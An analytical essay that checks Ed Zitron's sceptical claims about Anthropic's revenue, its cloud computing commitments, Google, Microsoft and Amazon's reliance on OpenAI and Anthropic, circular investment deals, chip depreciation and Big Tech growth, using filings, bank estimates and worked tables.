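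Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, which presumably includes the cloud companies' share. Even if that share made up the whole amount, the narrower method would reduce first-half revenue by 19%, from $16.3 billion to $13.1 billion.

The comparison with OpenAI changes more, because OpenAI's revenue also has to be counted by Anthropic's wider method. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI by annualised revenue. At the end of September, OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by Anthropic's. Anthropic's was then between $65 billion and $80 billion, so the two companies may have been almost level. For the third quarter, Anthropic reported 70% more revenue than OpenAI ($17 billion against $10 billion). If OpenAI's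 quarterly revenue would also be 40% higher under Anthropic's method, Anthropic's lead shrinks to about 20%.

### Zitron's $3.6 billion

Zitron estimated Anthropic's 2025 revenue from annualised figures. An annualised figure of $5 billion means about $417 million a month, so he multiplied each monthly amount by the number of months it covered and added up the results. His total was $3.6 billion, but the leaked figure was $4.5 billion, so he suspected that something was wrong with Anthropic's numbers.

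Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, checked the spreadsheet and found that the dates were wrong and that the numbers work out once the errors are fixed. Luu quotes Lee's list of errors and another commenter's discovery that the spreadsheet contained a 30 February. The table estimates the size of each error from the annualised figures that Zitron had collected. *Where's Ed*, a flyingpenguin blog post supporting Zitron, lists those figures by date.

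| Error | Effect on the total, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Left out 1–10 February | −0.03 |
| Counted 1–10 March twice | +0.04 |
| Counted 21 August to 21 October as one month | −0.42 to −0.58 |
| Left out 21 October to 1 November | −0.21 |

The two mistakes early in the year nearly cancel each other out. The two autumn mistakes matter much more because Anthropic was several times larger by then. Correcting all four raises the total to between $4.2 billion and $4.4 billion.

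Most of the remaining gap comes from treating growth as a series of steps and from the way Anthropic calculates the figures. If revenue rose steadily between the published dates, the year's total is about $4.35 billion. Each figure is mostly an average of the previous four weeks, so it describes the business as it was about two weeks earlier. Correcting for this lag adds $0.3 billion, bringing the total to $4.65 billion, within 2% of the figure in the prospectus.

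Zitron had a better reason for suspicion in March. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, swore in a court filing dated 9 March that revenue had exceeded "$5 billion to date", while Zitron added up the revenue implied by annualised figures up to 3 March and got $6.66 billion. Breakingviews, as quoted in a forum thread started by latinodev, cited a person familiar with the matter who said Rao's figure covered 2023 to December 2025. The annualised figures imply about $2.2 billion of revenue in the first nine weeks of 2026, which is more than enough to explain the difference.

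Still, "to date" poorly described a total that was more than two months old at a company growing this fast. By 9 March the real total was probably above $7 billion. Zitron was right to ask about it. But in May he was still arguing that the leaks could be true only if Anthropic had made "virtually no revenue in its previous years". The prospectus shows $4.585 billion in 2025 alone. By June, he was using the leaked $4.5 billion in his own calculation.

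### The 2027 cloud bill

Zitron doubts Anthropic's future revenue more than its past revenue. In the Bloomberg interview, he cited an estimate by UBS that Anthropic will bring Google Cloud $76 billion in 2027. "How is Anthropic going to afford that?" he asked, according to PPC Land.

The Google bill is larger than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. If sales keep growing as they have since July, 2026 revenue will be about $54 billion. Revenue would then have to rise by 41% in 2027 just to cover the Google bill, and nothing would be left for other suppliers or staff.

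A more realistic test is whether Anthropic could cover all its costs. It came close to breaking even in the third quarter, when it spent 58% of its revenue on computing. If that is about the most it can afford, it needs revenue of *B*/(0.58*g*), where *B* is the Google bill and *g* is Google's share of all the computing Anthropic buys.

| Google's share of computing costs | Total computing costs, $ billion | Revenue needed in 2027, $ billion | Multiple of 2026 revenue | Monthly growth needed from October 2026 |
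|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76 | 131 | 2.4 | 6% |
| 75% | 101 | 174 | 3.2 | 10% |
| 50% | 152 | 261 | 4.8 | 14% |

Between July and October, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by about 7% a month. At that pace the company would take in roughly $143 billion in 2027. That would be enough only if Google supplied nearly all its computing, but Anthropic also buys from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Growth would therefore have to speed up again, though not to the pace of 2026, when revenue will have risen almost twelvefold.

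Anthropic may also pay less than UBS expects. Its contracts require it to pay its suppliers a total of $69.8 billion in the 12 months to September 2027. UBS's estimate for Google alone is higher, so it seems to include a steep rise late in 2027, or purchases that Anthropic had not yet committed to and could skip if it lacked customers.

Anthropic can almost certainly cover its costs in 2027, even if its revenue that year doesn't. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before selling shares worth $81 billion. Existing shareholders planned to sell alongside the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and if they did, some of the $81 billion went to them. If revenue levelled off at $80 billion a year, Anthropic bought only what its contracts require, and its other costs were about $23 billion, it would fall short by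 about $13 billion. Even in the most expensive row of the table, the shortfall would be $95 billion, which its cash and investments could cover for at least a year.

The later years are more dangerous. Anthropic's commitments total $895.4 billion, of which $447.5 billion falls due before 2031. Payments in that period average $116 billion a year after the first 12 months. At the third-quarter ratio, that would take about $200 billion of annual revenue. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity it does not use, and Franzen notes that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on other agreements. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September, and 79% of revenue comes from customers who pay by use and who "can walk at any time", according to the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*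 (Kahn, 2026).

### Demand and the cost of the next model

Anthropic had forecast a little over $15 billion of revenue for 2026, and sceptics doubted that companies this large could grow so fast, according to Understanding AI's *It still doesn’t look like there’s an AI bubble* in March. Anthropic exceeded that forecast in the third quarter alone. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous 12 months. Anthropic depended heavily on its five largest customers, which brought in about a quarter of revenue, but they could not account for most of its growth.

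Anthropic is also not attracting this demand by selling below cost. Even if all its third-quarter computing spending had gone to serving customers, revenue would have exceeded that spending by 72%. Zitron could still say that many customers are wasting money on AI, as Uber did at first. If other customers learn to use AI more without spending more, as Uber later did, Anthropic's revenue will grow more slowly than its usage. Its price cuts and discounts already reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

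Anthropic's operating results already include the cost of training, so in the third quarter it nearly broke even while building its next models. But the published computing figure combines training with inference, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would earn if it trained less. Anthropic may not be able to train less. Its revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because users disliked several of its new models while OpenAI's had improved. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it develops AI that can improve itself. If each new model costs more to train and customers leave whenever a rival's is better, Anthropic could keep growing quickly for years without making much profit.

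## Google, Microsoft and Amazon and their two largest AI customers

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing from data centre owners, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest. In the Bloomberg interview of 31 July 2026, Zitron argued that investors in these three companies wrongly think capital expenditure serves "diverse and spread out AI demand", when much of it builds data centres for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both lose money. He called this "kind of a scandal". If he is right, the cloud companies' growth depends on whether those two customers can keep paying them.

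### The two companies' share of cloud revenue

Zitron relied on two banks' estimates reported by PPC Land. UBS expects OpenAI and Anthropic to account for 27% of Google Cloud's revenue in 2026 and more than 48%, or over $124 billion, in 2027. Barclays puts their share of Microsoft's cloud revenue at 13% in 2026 and 18% in 2027.

If $124 billion is 48% of the total, Google Cloud will take in about $258 billion in 2027. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported revenue of $30.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $123 billion annualised, so sales would have to more than double. Fortune (2026) gave revenue of $17.7 billion for the last quarter of 2025, so Google Cloud has since grown by about 20% a quarter. To reach $258 billion, it would need to grow only slightly faster, by about 23% a quarter until the end of 2027. Google has also begun to sell,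 as well as rent out, its own AI chips, called TPUs. Tunguz (2026) reported that most of the revenue from these sales will arrive in 2027.

UBS's figures also imply strong growth in sales to other customers. If Google Cloud keeps growing at 20% a quarter, its 2026 revenue will be about $114 billion, with $31 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic and $83 billion from other customers. Revenue from those other customers would then rise about 60% in 2027, to $134 billion, compared with annual growth of 48% for Google Cloud as a whole at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic would still account for nearly two-thirds of Google Cloud's growth in 2027.

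The meaning of the Barclays percentages depends on which Microsoft business they describe. Azure, which rents out computing, took in $33.2 billion in the third quarter, according to *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial publisher 格隆汇. Microsoft Cloud, a wider category that includes online Office subscriptions, took in $63.9 billion. Zitron described the business as much bigger than Google Cloud, which is true only of the wider category. Thirteen per cent of Microsoft Cloud's third-quarter revenue is $8.3 billion. If the two AI customers spend all of that on Azure, they supply a quarter of Azure's revenue, so the 13 per cent Zitron quoted understates his case.

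OpenAI and Anthropic's spending on computing puts a rough upper limit on their share of the combined revenue of Google Cloud, Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in the third quarter, and OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion in 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter. Together, that is $22.4 billion, or 20% of the $110 billion the three clouds took in. If OpenAI is keeping to its plan, the true share is lower, because both companies also buy computing elsewhere. In June, Zitron estimated the share at "20% or more".

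### Microsoft's growth in 2025

Zitron also told Bloomberg that OpenAI accounted for 69% of the 2025 growth in Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud segment, which includes Azure, and that the segment would have grown by only 8% without OpenAI. These figures imply total growth of about 26% (8% divided by 0.31). That is consistent with Microsoft's quarterly results, in which the segment grew by 21%, 26%, 28% and 29% in the four quarters of 2025. The segment's revenue for the year was $120.5 billion, about $25 billion more than in 2024.

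But 69% of $25 billion is $17.2 billion, the full amount OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025. Zitron appears to have counted all of it as growth, which would be correct only if OpenAI had paid Microsoft nothing in 2024, when Microsoft was already its main supplier of computing. The 8% figure comes from the same mistake.

OpenAI's costs in 2024 were $12.5 billion. If half of that went to Microsoft, as in 2025, Microsoft received about $6.3 billion in 2024, and OpenAI's payments rose by $10.9 billion in 2025. OpenAI would then have supplied about 44% of the segment's growth, and sales to everyone else would have grown by about 16%, twice the rate Zitron gave. Shareholders would still want to know that a single customer supplied that much of the growth.

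### How one circular deal works

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nvidia makes most of the chips that cloud companies buy for AI.

| Step | Who pays whom | What the companies record |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nvidia buy Anthropic shares | Microsoft and Nvidia pay Anthropic | An investment for the buyers, but no revenue for Anthropic |
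| Anthropic signs the Azure contract | Nobody yet | Backlog for Microsoft |
| Microsoft buys chips for the contract | Microsoft pays Nvidia | Revenue for Nvidia, capital expenditure for Microsoft |
| Anthropic uses the computing | Anthropic pays Microsoft | Revenue for Microsoft, a cost for Anthropic |
| New investors pay more for Anthropic shares | The new investors pay Anthropic | A gain for Microsoft and Nvidia on their stakes |

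The last step can raise a company's reported profit without bringing it any cash. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake in the quarter to June 2026. Amazon gained $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments in the third quarter of 2025, and its net income fell a year later largely because it had no such gain, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). These gains count towards net income but not operating income, so operating income is the better measure of how the cloud business is doing.

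Microsoft's $5 billion can pay for at most a sixth of the original $30 billion contract. Even if Anthropic also spent Nvidia's $10 billion on Azure, it would have to get the other half elsewhere. The contract has also grown. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported that Anthropic must now spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, whether or not it uses the computing. The two investments would cover a third of that minimum.

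Some of Anthropic's other deals tie a supplier's funding more directly to its sales to Anthropic. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes an agreement under which Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion instalments, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. The chip company Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and offers it credit to pay the rent.

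### When supplier finance hides weak demand

Suppliers have long financed their customers. A car maker that lends a nurse the price of a car helps sell it, but she wants the car anyway and repays the loan from her wages. If she had no income and the car maker kept lending her money for the repayments, the loan would hide weak demand. Something like this happened in the late 1990s, when the equipment maker Lucent lent young telephone companies money to buy its products. When many of them failed, Lucent lost both the loans and the customers.

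Comparing what a customer earns from outsiders with what it pays its suppliers is one way to tell the two cases apart. Anthropic took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which more than covered the $18.9 billion it spent on computing. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025 and paid $17.2 billion to Microsoft alone. Even with no other costs, OpenAI would have needed $4.1 billion from investors to pay Microsoft.

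Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the whole industry has OpenAI's problem. Rogelberg (2026), in *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense*, quotes him saying that the boom's profits are "currently being funded by investors rather than earned from customers". Slok calculated an average operating margin of 41% for chip and equipment makers and minus 59% for companies that sell models and applications. Within the second group, the two biggest model companies differ widely. Anthropic's operating margin was minus 3% in the third quarter, while OpenAI lost more than its revenue.

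Zitron also counts the data centres as a subsidy. A Microsoft executive testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman that the partnership with OpenAI had cost Microsoft more than $100 billion, of which only $13 billion was direct investment. Zitron adds infrastructure costs like these to the money the two AI companies have raised and puts the companies' "true cost" at no less than $500 billion. But Microsoft still owns the infrastructure it paid for, and OpenAI pays to use it, so Microsoft has not given OpenAI the cost of building it. Microsoft does risk losing money if OpenAI leaves and no other customer wants the capacity.

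### Capital expenditure and cash

| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Alphabet (Google) | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 30.7 | 33.2 (Azure) | 46.0 |
| Growth in cloud revenue over a year | 103% | 48% | 39% |
| Capital expenditure | 51.4 | 39.4 | 75.9 |
| Capital expenditure planned for all of 2026 | about 200 | about 175 | about 220 |

The capital expenditure figures cover each whole company, so they include Amazon's warehouses and the servers that run Google Search. Microsoft's $39.4 billion is the cash it paid for property and equipment. It spent $45.2 billion by its own wider measure.

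Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter and minus $9.1 billion in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reported that the company borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter and sold $12.4 billion of new shares. It had announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June. Some of the cash went into inventory rather than data centres. Alphabet put $11 billion into inventory in the first nine months of the year, probably largely TPU systems that it plans to sell. Over those nine months, capital expenditure exceeded cash from operations by about $4.8 billion.

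Amazon has used up more cash. Its free cash flow for the 12 months to September was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier, even though its operations brought in 29% more cash. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, still expects to spend $220 billion this year, up from $128 billion in 2025. Microsoft is in a more comfortable position. Its third-quarter operating income of $45.9 billion was more than it paid for property and equipment, and *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (The Irish Times, 2026) contrasted it with the other big spenders.

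In June, Zitron predicted that the cloud companies' capital expenditure would exceed their cash flow from the third quarter. Alphabet's already had by then, and Amazon's did over the year as a whole. Alphabet expects to spend $300 billion in 2027, and Amazon says its spending will rise significantly. They could cut these plans, but probably not quickly. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which run beyond 2031.

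A company can have negative free cash flow even when demand is strong, because it has to pay for data centres before customers pay to use them. Luke Lango, an analyst whom Gerut quotes, thinks Alphabet's difficulty is funding its data centres, not finding customers for them. The cloud businesses are very profitable. Google Cloud's operating income tripled in a year to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and AWS's rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. But those profits depend on how long the companies assume their chips will last.

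### How long the chips last

Microsoft and Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of their servers from four years to six in 2022 and 2023. Amazon also used six years, but cut this to five for some equipment at the start of 2025, citing the pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two to three years would be more realistic, because Nvidia releases much better chips so often.

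Suppose a cloud company buys $6 billion of chips. Each year it rents them out for $2.5 billion and pays $0.7 billion for power and staff, leaving $1.8 billion before depreciation. The table shows its yearly profit in $ billion, ignoring tax and interest.

| What happens to the chips | Assumed life | Each of years 1–3 | Each of years 4–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They earn the same rent for six years | Six years | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
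| They earn the same rent for six years | Three years | −0.2 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Nobody will rent them after year 3 | Six years | 0.8, then a write-off of 3.0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Nobody will rent them after year 3 | Three years | −0.2 | 0 | −0.6 |

The accountants' assumption changes when the profit appears, but the total profit depends on how long customers keep renting the chips. Critics worry about the third row, where the company reports a healthy profit for three years and shareholders learn only at the end that it has lost money overall.

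Microsoft spent about three-quarters of the $45.2 billion on short-lived assets such as chips. At that rate it would buy about $136 billion of them in a year. Spreading that cost over three years instead of six would lower its annual profit by $23 billion, about 12% of its current operating income. Each further year of buying at this rate would add to this reduction until the first chips were three years old.

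Much of the recent spending has not yet been recorded as an expense. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose 114% in the year to the third quarter, but its depreciation rose only 49%, to $8.4 billion. Depreciation will therefore keep rising for years, even if the company stops increasing its spending.

In June, Zitron attacked a report by the research firm Exponential View, which had calculated that AI sales of $25 billion exceeded $21 billion of AI depreciation in the first quarter of 2026. The firm assumed that computing equipment lasts six years. Zitron answered that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone had recorded $33.4 billion of depreciation. But his total appears to cover everything the companies own, including Amazon's warehouses and delivery vans, so it is too high to compare with AI sales. His figure of $4.4 billion for Google also looks too low, because Alphabet had recorded $5.6 billion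 two quarters earlier.

Few of these chips will physically wear out in three years, but they lose their value when newer ones do the same work so much more cheaply that customers won't pay enough to cover the old chips' electricity. During a shortage, customers take whatever they can get, so old chips stay in use and a six-year life looks reasonable. If demand fell, customers would probably give up the oldest chips first. The cloud companies would lose revenue and have to write off equipment at the same time.

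### Whether demand exceeds supply

The cloud companies say they cannot build fast enough to meet demand. Jassy told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up". Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded the company's computing capacity. This is plausible, since Google Cloud could not have doubled its revenue in a year with empty data centres. But two customers with a great deal of investors' money can also cause a shortage, so sales to everyone else are a better test of Zitron's argument.

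Azure's sales to other customers seem to be growing quickly. If the two AI companies paid Azure $8.3 billion in the third quarter, as the Barclays estimate suggests, and OpenAI paid about $4.3 billion a year earlier, Azure's revenue from other customers rose by about 37%. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that the 500 largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Amazon's Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers. Amazon did not give the dollar amount.

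Amazon's revenue from Anthropic can also include spending by other companies that use Claude through Bedrock. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) that Anthropic made 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through cloud marketplaces. When a customer uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon earns a fee for the computing as well as its share of the price, according to SemiAnalysis. If Anthropic failed, a bank that uses Claude this way could switch to another model on Bedrock, and Amazon might keep much of the business.

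Zitron's case is stronger when AI is separated from ordinary cloud computing, such as storing files and running websites. In April, Microsoft reported annualised AI revenue of $37 billion, more than double the year before. At that growth rate, it would have reached about $55 billion by the third quarter. The Barclays estimate implies that OpenAI and Anthropic would account for $33 billion of that, or 60%. Most of the new capital expenditure is for AI, so Zitron's description of whom it serves may be roughly right for Microsoft, even though three-quarters of Azure's revenue comes from other customers.

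He overstated the gap between Microsoft's AI sales and its spending, though. He wrote that the $37 billion came to $3.08 billion a month, "less than a tenth" of Microsoft's $31.9 billion in capital expenditure for the quarter. That compares one month of revenue with three months of spending. AI revenue for the full quarter was 29% of capital expenditure, and the equipment will keep generating revenue for years.

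Meta spent $31.1 billion in the second quarter without selling any computing to OpenAI or Anthropic. It wants the chips for its own products, and Google and Microsoft also use some of theirs for search, Office and their own models. Zitron considers Meta's spending a waste. He may be right, but that would be a different problem from depending on two customers.

The companies also point to their contracted backlogs, which reached $578 billion at AWS and $677 billion at Microsoft by the end of September. But backlog can be as concentrated as revenue. In January, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI made up about 45% of its backlog, then $625 billion, and that the rest had grown 28% in a year. Anthropic's minimum payments to AWS equal 19% of AWS's backlog. In June, Zitron said OpenAI and Anthropic together made up half or more of the cloud companies' backlogs, which is close to the 45% Microsoft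 disclosed for OpenAI alone.

One large order can also distort year-to-year comparisons. Microsoft's backlog grew 73% in the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026), but the value of new business orders fell 12% in the latest quarter. 格隆汇 attributes the fall to a very large Azure order a year earlier.

American accounting rules don't require a company to disclose a customer that brings in less than 10% of its total revenue, so investors have to rely on bank estimates of what OpenAI and Anthropic pay. Together, the two account for only about 9% of Microsoft's revenue, because Microsoft also sells so much else. Alphabet may soon have to disclose Anthropic's payments. UBS expects these to reach $76 billion in 2027, which would meet the 10% threshold unless Alphabet's total revenue exceeded $760 billion. Alphabet now takes in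 about $510 billion a year.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon could settle most of the argument sooner by publishing their cloud revenue, growth and backlog with and without the customers in which they own shares. They would also need to disclose how much of their new AI capacity those customers use, which is the subject of Zitron's claim. The most useful figures for the depreciation dispute would be how much chips of each age rent for and what share of the time they are in use. If four-year-old chips still earned much more than they cost to run after the shortage ended, assuming a six-year life would look reasonable.

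## Whether Big Tech has run out of ways to grow

Zitron's July 2026 remark about an industry running out of hypergrowth ideas goes back at least to June 2024, when he made a similar argument in *The Rot-Com Bubble*. He wrote that between 2005 and 2018, technology companies kept finding enormous new markets, such as smartphone apps, social media and cloud computing. Since about 2019, he argued, they had struggled to find another, but their investors still expected one.

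He thinks Google, Meta and Amazon could be respectably profitable with flat growth, but investors would punish them for it. Start-ups face the same pressure. He cites the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who wrote in 2010 that surviving as a small company with no chance of rapid growth was worse than "startup hell".

Meanwhile, the old markets had fewer new customers left to win. Only 100 million people came online between 2022 and 2023, the slowest growth in 18 years. Zitron says technology companies responded by promoting a series of doubtful products as the next huge market. He lists NFTs (tradable certificates of ownership for digital items), cryptocurrency, the metaverse and Microsoft's HoloLens 2 augmented reality glasses. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spent $36 billion on the metaverse, a virtual world. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2021 that he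 "could not overstate" how much of a breakthrough the metaverse was, but Microsoft dropped it for AI two years later.

Zitron thought AI was easier to sell to investors because it had "the hint of utility, the scent of a product". Every company could hope for the next Amazon Web Services, which had about $600 million of revenue in 2010 and now takes in $46 billion a quarter.

Zitron makes three claims that evidence could contradict: that growth outside AI has slowed, that companies chose AI because they had no alternative, and that AI will not bring the growth back.

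### Web traffic and the "dying company"

Zitron's main evidence in 2024 was web traffic. In *Tech’s biggest businesses have stopped growing. AI can’t solve that for them*, a shorter version of the essay for the news site Sherwood, he reported that visits to Facebook's website had fallen by 27.7% since 2021, visits to Amazon's by 11.6% and visits to Google's by 5.3%.

These figures came from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, and exclude app users. Zitron acknowledged this, but wrote in the longer essay that it was unlikely to matter much for most of the sites. It could matter a lot for Facebook, which most people open on a phone. Luu considers outside estimates like these useless for anything finer than an order of magnitude, and points out that Meta's own figures generally show people using its products more.

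Visits are also a poor guide to revenue. According to Luu, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in a November 2024 talk and said that none of the big technology companies "really know how to grow". Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2024 and 22% in 2025, to $201 billion. Its operating profit rose 20% in 2025, to $83 billion.

| Revenue growth over a year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
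|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 16% | 22% | 22% | 30% | 26% |
| Alphabet | 9% | 14% | 15% | 23% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 12% | 15% | 17% | 18% | 19% |

Luu compiled the figures up to June 2026, using calendar years for all three companies. His percentages for the first half of 2026 fit the companies' filings for the first half of 2025, when revenue was $89.8 billion at Meta, $186.7 billion at Alphabet and $146.5 billion at Microsoft. The third-quarter figures come from Meta (2026), Xinhua and Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026).

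In *The Rot-Com Bubble*, Zitron doubted that customers had enough unmet needs to produce "perpetual double-digit revenue growth". All three companies have kept up double-digit growth since then. But their revenue totals include AI sales, so they don't show whether growth outside AI has slowed.

### Growth without the cloud

Alphabet and Microsoft sell most of their AI through their cloud businesses, so the simplest way to measure their growth without AI is to exclude those businesses. Google Cloud accounted for about 60% of Alphabet's growth in the third quarter, and Azure for about 75% of Microsoft's. Without them, Alphabet grew by 11% and Microsoft by 7%.

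Microsoft's revenue from several older products is falling. Windows and devices fell 22%, and Xbox content and services fell 2%. Microsoft 365 subscriptions for businesses grew 17%, but some of that growth comes from selling the AI assistant Copilot. Zitron's description of a mature company that needs something new fits this part of Microsoft well.

Google's older businesses are still growing, but more slowly than before. Search revenue rose 12% in the third quarter, compared with 15% in the same quarter of 2025. YouTube's advertising revenue rose 9% (Cobb, 2026, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*). Rijo found in Alphabet's filing that clicks on Google's advertisements grew 8% in the quarter but 11% over nine months, which implies growth of 12% or 13% in the first half.

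Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was leading people to search more and that searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. If so, people may be clicking on fewer advertisements per search, perhaps because an AI answer at the top of the page means they don't need to. AI could then be increasing the use of Google's main product by more than it increases the product's revenue.

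However, leaving out the whole cloud business is too harsh a test, because some of its growth comes from ordinary cloud computing unrelated to AI.

### Growth without OpenAI and Anthropic

Zitron's best reply to the growth figures is that some of the growth is circular. Alphabet and Microsoft own shares in AI companies that buy computing from them, and OpenAI alone accounted for perhaps 44% of the 2025 growth in the Microsoft segment that includes Azure. Because Alphabet and Microsoft help to pay for these purchases, the growth does not necessarily mean they have found a new market.

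Without the two AI companies' payments (about $8.3 billion by the Barclays estimate, compared with $4.3 billion from OpenAI a year earlier), Microsoft's revenue would have grown by about 14%.

UBS's estimate for Alphabet, 27% of Google Cloud's revenue, comes to $8.3 billion in the third quarter. The table below subtracts that amount from Alphabet's 2026 revenue but subtracts nothing from its 2025 revenue, as if the two companies had bought nothing from Google a year earlier. This makes the remaining growth look smaller than it was.

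| Third quarter of 2026 | Meta | Alphabet | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 64.6 | 127.6 | 92.3 |
| Growth over a year | 26% | 25% | 19% |
| Growth without OpenAI and Anthropic (estimate) | 26% | 17% | 14% |
| Growth without Google Cloud or Azure | 26% | 11% | 7% |

The two AI companies' share of Google Cloud has probably been rising during the year. But even if it had already reached the 48% that UBS expects for 2027, Alphabet would have grown by about 10% without the two companies. Circular deals explain a good part of the recent acceleration at Alphabet and Microsoft, but both would still be growing without them.

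### Meta's advertising

Meta is the hardest case for Zitron because it has no cloud business to exclude. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reported that advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in third-quarter revenue. In July, Meta was still only planning to sell computing capacity, and The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026) described the plans as in development and subject to change. Even if Meta had begun selling capacity by the autumn, and all its non-advertising revenue came from those sales, they would make up only 2.4% of the total.

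Some of Meta's advertisers are AI companies, but their ad spending cannot account for much of its growth either. OpenAI's entire sales and marketing expense in 2025 was $5.7 billion, less than 3% of Meta's revenue that year.

Meta showed 10% more advertisements in the third quarter than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Together these imply revenue growth of about 25% (1.10 × 1.14), close to the actual 26%. Zitron had suggested that companies with fewer visitors would try to earn more from each visit, and Meta's higher prices are consistent with that. But advertisers can spend their money elsewhere, so they would be unlikely to pay 14% more for advertisements on a dying network unless those advertisements were selling more.

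Meta points to AI-powered recommendation and advertising systems as a source of growth, so its growth does involve AI in the broad sense. But Meta was using machine learning to rank posts and choose advertisements long before ChatGPT, and Zitron excludes such systems from his definition of AI. He therefore cannot count them as evidence that Meta depends on AI.

Zitron's claim that Meta has failed to find a second business is better supported. In Where's Your Ed At, he put advertising at around 97% of its revenue and listed products it had abandoned, including a phone, a personal assistant and two copies of Snapchat. Advertising now makes up nearly 98% of revenue. Meta has had trouble inventing new markets, as Zitron says, but it has still grown quickly.

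### Whether AI has brought growth back

Zitron wrote in 2024 that the moment when generative AI would prove itself and change everything "isn't coming". Since 2023, annual revenue growth has risen from 9% to 25% at Alphabet and from 12% to 19% at Microsoft, mostly because of their cloud businesses. AI has so far supplied fast revenue growth, and NFTs and the metaverse did nothing comparable for either company.

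It has also been much more expensive than the earlier products. Meta's capital expenditure was $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, nearly as much as the $36 billion Zitron counted for the metaverse. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that this spending was up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and that free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion. Meta's operating income fell 37%, mostly because of a $10 billion legal settlement over the safety of young users. Without the settlement, operating income would have risen about 12%, less than half as fast as revenue.

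In 2024, Zitron claimed that AI would fail to produce growth. He can fairly say now that fast revenue growth does not make the spending worthwhile, but that is a different argument, about returns.

### Why the companies chose AI

Managers chose AI before they had these growth figures, so the figures don't support Luu's conclusion that AI cannot have been a desperate move. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Meta was heading for its first fall in annual revenue, and the next year Alphabet grew by only 9%. Their managers could have been desperate then and got lucky. Bad results wouldn't prove desperation either, because a company with plenty of ideas can still pick a poor one.

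Some of what Meta has done since then fits Zitron's account. Gerut reported that Meta would pay for part of its AI spending with money from Reality Labs, its loss-making virtual reality business, so it is moving money from one candidate for the next huge market to another. Investors also reacted as Zitron would expect. Meta's shares had fallen nearly 15% in 2026 before the first report of its plan to sell computing, and they rose more than 10% on the day of that report. Dina (2026), in *Meta's best week since 2024, explained by one word*, reported a 15% gain over the week in which Meta presented the plan.

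But if companies spend on AI because their other businesses have stalled, those with the slowest growth elsewhere should spend the most. In the third quarter, capital expenditure was 54% of revenue at Meta, 43% at Microsoft and 40% at Alphabet, yet Meta's older business is growing by far the fastest of the three. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and Zitron could answer that Meta is the most anxious because it depends on a single business.

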